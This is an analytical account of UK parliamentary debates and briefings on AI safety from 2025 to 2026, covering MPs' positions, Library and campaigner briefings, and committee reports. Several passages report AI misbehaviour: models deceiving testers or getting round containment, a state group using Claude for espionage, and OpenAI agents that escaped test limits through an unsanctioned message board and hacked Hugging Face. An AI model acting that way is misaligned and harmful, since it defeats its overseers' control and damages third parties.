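Mohamed said the debate was about whether AI "could directly harm or kill people". His examples were cyber-attacks, biological threats, autonomous weapons and systems that people could no longer control. This scope left out discrimination, copyright and most of what MPs had discussed in the earlier debates.

Mohamed also spoke about job losses, scams, the electricity that data centres use, and people whose psychotic symptoms get worse as they talk to chatbots. OpenAI had estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show signs of a mental health emergency in a given week. Mohamed multiplied this by 800 million weekly users and said that about 560,000 people a week were affected. The arithmetic is right, but the figure covers all users who show such signs, some of whom would have been ill without ChatGPT.

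His best evidence for the danger he had defined was an attack that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations. The model did 80% to 90% of the work without human help. On loss of control, he relied on warnings from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and on tests in which models had deceived people or got round their containment. Such tests show that a model can do these things, but not how often it would do them in ordinary use.

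Mohamed complained that a sandwich was more regulated than an AI company. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, depended on companies' goodwill. He wanted a cross-party AI bill and suggested a select committee for AI alone. Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, replied that existing committees were already looking at AI. The week before, the technology secretary had told Onwurah's committee that she would legislate where needed, but she had not committed to an AI bill.

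### What other MPs meant by safety

Most of the other speakers talked about harms people were already experiencing. Chatbots came up most often. Emily Darlington, who had also spoken in the copyright debate, said that Amazon's Alexa had told a ten-year-old to touch a live electrical wire. Luke Charters, another Labour MP, wanted chatbots to rely on the NHS for medical advice. Anneliese Dodds, also Labour, asked whether the Online Safety Act 2023 covered chatbots at all.

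Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and equality lawyer, said that AI tools suggested lower hourly rates to female freelancers than to male ones. Jim Shannon of the Democratic Unionist Party described fraudsters in Northern Ireland who cloned the voices of relatives to ask for emergency money. Ayoub Khan, an independent, feared that networks of automated accounts would fake public support. Chris Evans returned to copyright and the pirated novels that companies use for training.

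In August a company in Mark Sewards's Leeds constituency built "AI Mark", an online replica of him that answered constituents in his voice. When its restrictions were loose, it was entertaining but unreliable, and wrote dating profiles and incorrect haikus about Nigel Farage. Tightening them made it hardly better than an ordinary chatbot. Sewards read thousands of transcripts, found that the replica had made more work for him, and shut it down that month. His experience was the only first-hand evidence in the debate that safety restrictions can make AI less useful, though it is a small example.

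Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, doubted that Parliament could regulate a technology, and compared the idea to regulating the wheel instead of the car. He thought most harms were old ones that AI made quicker and easier. But he pointed out that the same question can produce different answers, so the usual way of testing software, with known inputs and expected results, doesn't work. This weakens his argument against regulating the technology itself, because if a company can't predict how its system will behave, a rule about how customers use it may come too late.

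Only Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru spent his whole speech on the most advanced systems. He wanted a global ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. He asked the government to bring the United States and China together at a safety summit, because he thought recent summits had put economic growth first.

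### The front benches

Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, called for an AI safety agency, possibly headquartered in Britain, and a "digital Bill of Rights". Dawn Butler, who chaired the debate, had also wanted such a bill in 2023.

Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, accused the government of inconsistency. Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models, but the technology secretary had recently suggested there would be no general AI law in this Parliament. Spencer said the uncertainty was discouraging investment. He warned against copying the EU's AI law but did not say whether a Conservative government would legislate.

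He was more definite about extreme risk. He said that hostile states would not observe international rules on AI development, that it was naive or even dangerous to think they would, and that Britain therefore had to build up its own capabilities quickly. This is a serious objection to Lake's prohibition, which would fail if a major power ignored it, but a weaker one to Mohamed's bill, which would have bound companies in Britain whatever other countries did.

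Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister answering his first Westminster Hall debate, said the government would regulate "the vast majority of AI" at the point of use, where data protection, equality and competition law and the Online Safety Act already applied. Russell interrupted to say she knew of no British case on the kind of algorithmic bias she had described. Narayan offered to look at any gap she could identify.

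He did not mention superintelligence, and he said nothing about a new AI law except that the government did not speculate about legislation. He mentioned a new offence covering AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material, and said that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. He replied to Lake that Britain was working with its allies on security standards and norms.

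Regulation at the point of use makes sense for a bank's credit scores or an employer's recruitment software, but it does little to address Mohamed's main worry, because a model could escape control in its developer's own tests, before any customer had used it. In May 2026 the government still had no bill. Westminster Brief reported that when an opposition MP asked where it was, a minister replied that 75% of the AI opportunities action plan, the government's plan for growth through AI, was complete.

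### Campaigners' briefings and the Library's

Mohamed began his speech by thanking three people who had helped him prepare. Two were from PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, and the third had written a book about extinction through superintelligence. He urged all MPs to read the briefing that PauseAI had sent them but did not mention the Library's pack.

Mohamed cited a Library research briefing for the figures that data centres used 2.5% of UK electricity and that their consumption would rise fourfold by 2030. This is a typical use of Library material, since few MPs would question a Library figure, while a critic might dismiss one from a campaign group. But the figures were about energy, which was outside Mohamed's definition of the debate. On loss of control, where an impartial account would have helped most, he quoted only people who thought the danger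 serious.

The House of Lords Library gave such an account in a briefing for a Lords debate that winter. It quoted the AI Security Institute's finding that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. It also reported that experts disagreed about when, if ever, loss of control would become a significant risk. Mohamed's speech would have been less alarming and more accurate if it had mentioned this disagreement.

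Campaigners have some advantages over the Library. They can recommend a policy, which the Library can't, and they can help an MP for weeks, whereas the final version of this pack came out the day before the debate. They can also attend debates, and Russell noticed people from ControlAI, another group concerned about superintelligence, in the public gallery. On 29 January 2026 the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked ControlAI for its support as he opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, according to Parallel Parliament.

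Mohamed accepted a group's help without adopting its whole programme, asking for a bill and a committee but never for a pause. The Library probably played a larger part than the thanks in Hansard show, because its advice to individual MPs is confidential.

### Jobs, tax and ownership, July 2026

In December, Neil Duncan-Jordan, the Labour MP for Poole, suggested a levy on companies that replace large numbers of workers with AI. On 8 July 2026 he led a Westminster Hall debate on government policy on AI and its impact on society. He proposed the levy again, along with retraining subsidies, schemes to move people into sectors short of workers, and better benefits for those who lost their jobs. Darren Jones had said in 2023 that the welfare system was not ready for AI.

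According to Westminster Brief, he argued that the tax system encourages automation because it taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital. If companies replace staff with software, the government loses income tax and national insurance just as more people need its help. He wanted ministers to consider extending the digital services tax to AI companies and raising it from 2% to the European average. He also agreed with the Trades Union Congress that employers should have to disclose their use of AI and negotiate over how they introduce it.

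The levy would be hard to design. A company that dismisses 500 people and installs an AI system would be easy to identify, but one that stops recruiting school leavers, or a new competitor that never employed many people, would have replaced no identifiable workers. Duncan-Jordan's own example raises this problem because it was about recruitment. He said record numbers of young people were out of work and education because many entry-level jobs had disappeared, and called this one of the first signs of AI's effect, but he gave no evidence of how many of those jobs had gone because of AI.

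Much of the speech was about ownership. Duncan-Jordan said that Britain owned little of the infrastructure and few of the models its economy would depend on, and he wanted public investment, co-operatives and strict conditions on companies' access to public assets. Mohamed intervened to ask whether dependence on six technology companies threatened national security.

Campaign material was prominent here too. Duncan-Jordan cited polling from the New Contract, which campaigns for AI that benefits workers. The polling found that only 7% of people expected the gains from AI to be shared fairly. He also said, without giving a source, that even a modest data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 homes. If a home uses about 2,700 kilowatt-hours a year, that is a constant load of about 30 megawatts, more than many existing data centres use but far less than the largest new ones. The obvious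 place to check his claim was the Library's briefing on data centres.

It is unclear whether the Library wrote a briefing for this debate. Its closest general paper was *AI regulation in the UK*, in an edition dated 31 March 2026. That paper covered the law on AI, so it would have been more useful to an MP interested in regulators than to one interested in tax.

### The Library's research briefing on AI safety

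The Library published a standard research briefing, *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), on 12 October 2026. It broadly describes AI safety as ways of reducing the potential risks from AI, and quotes the government's interpretation, the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. It also says that the concept is still developing, and that people disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to deal with them.

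This is much wider than Mohamed's definition. It covers deliberate harm, such as a fraudster's cloned voice, and accidental harm, such as a biased recruitment tool, so nearly everything MPs had raised in December 2025 would count. The wide definition fits the way MPs use the term, but it also makes debates easier for ministers to answer. Narayan could answer a debate about AI that might kill people by listing measures on chatbots and discrimination, all of which were relevant under it.

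Rough's briefing introduces the risks of AI and how governments and companies manage them. Unlike a pack, it is not tied to a debate, and its web page had already changed by 14 October. An MP new to the subject would probably learn more from the briefing than from a pack, though one who wanted to know what ministers had recently said about a particular motion might prefer the pack.

Other recent debate briefings touch on AI only indirectly. The pack for the 15 December 2025 petition debate on the Online Safety Act is filed under "Crime" and "Press and media", although Dodds and Spencer had both asked five days before it how the Act applied to chatbots. In December 2026 the Library's latest technology briefings included two for debates, one on the regulator Ofcom and one on digital exclusion, but none for a debate on AI.

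### The November debate and the events behind it

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They also hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah raised the incident with Narayan, by then minister for AI, in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Three days later, Narayan told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had also reported agents acting in ways their operators had not intended.

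Onwurah asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough and whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate. Her questions exposed the weakness in the policy Narayan had defended in December, because rules for the point of use would not have prevented damage that the agents did during a test. The incident also gave MPs better evidence than laboratory results, because the agents had attacked a real company.

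UK Parliament's *Next week in the House of Commons* (2026) lists a general debate on the "emerging risks of advanced AI" for Thursday 19 November, in the Chamber and in backbench time. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026), a *Cambrian News* report, named Lake as the MP who would open it. Both were published before that date, so they show what was planned, not what MPs said. The "first" in the headline is doubtful because Lake had spoken about regulating advanced AI in the December debate. It could be true only of debates in the Chamber or on that exact subject.

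A debate in the Chamber needs much more support than Mohamed's had. Lake's success in getting one suggests that concern about advanced AI had spread beyond a few enthusiasts. The July incident may not have been the cause, because the queue for the Chamber is long and Lake may have applied before it happened.

The Library seems not to have written a separate paper for the debate. The UK Parliament feed of its publications lists one for the International Men's Day debate, due in the Chamber on the same day, but none whose title matches Lake's. MPs could have used Rough's briefing or *AI regulation in the UK*, which the Library updated on 14 October.

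Both came out too early to include the most useful new document, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the committee published on 18 November, the day before the debate. The committee had begun hearings on AI safety on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered them the same day.

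The report identifies ten gaps in British policy. One is that nobody has a statutory power to inspect a model, which was Mohamed's complaint about the AI Security Institute. Other gaps concern independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory reporting of incidents, a power to stop dangerous work, and protection for whistleblowers. The committee also wanted controls on what companies do with models internally, including during training, which regulation at the point of use does not cover. MPs had to find the report themselves, because there was no pack finished on the eve of the debate that could have pointed them to it.

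On 30 November Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, answered questions from the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs. *Burnham* (Self, 2026), a report for Politics.co.uk, quotes him as saying that AI was near a "dangerous tipping point" and that countries should agree that humans must always keep control of it. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that he had just received a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development.

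Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote that Burnham had picked up many of the principles in the committee's report. Byrne has an obvious interest in saying so, and the institute's letter may have mattered more. Burnham also intended to put AI at the centre of Britain's plans for the G20 in 2027. That would partly meet Lake's December 2025 request for a summit on safety, though a principle of human control is much less specific than a ban on superintelligence.
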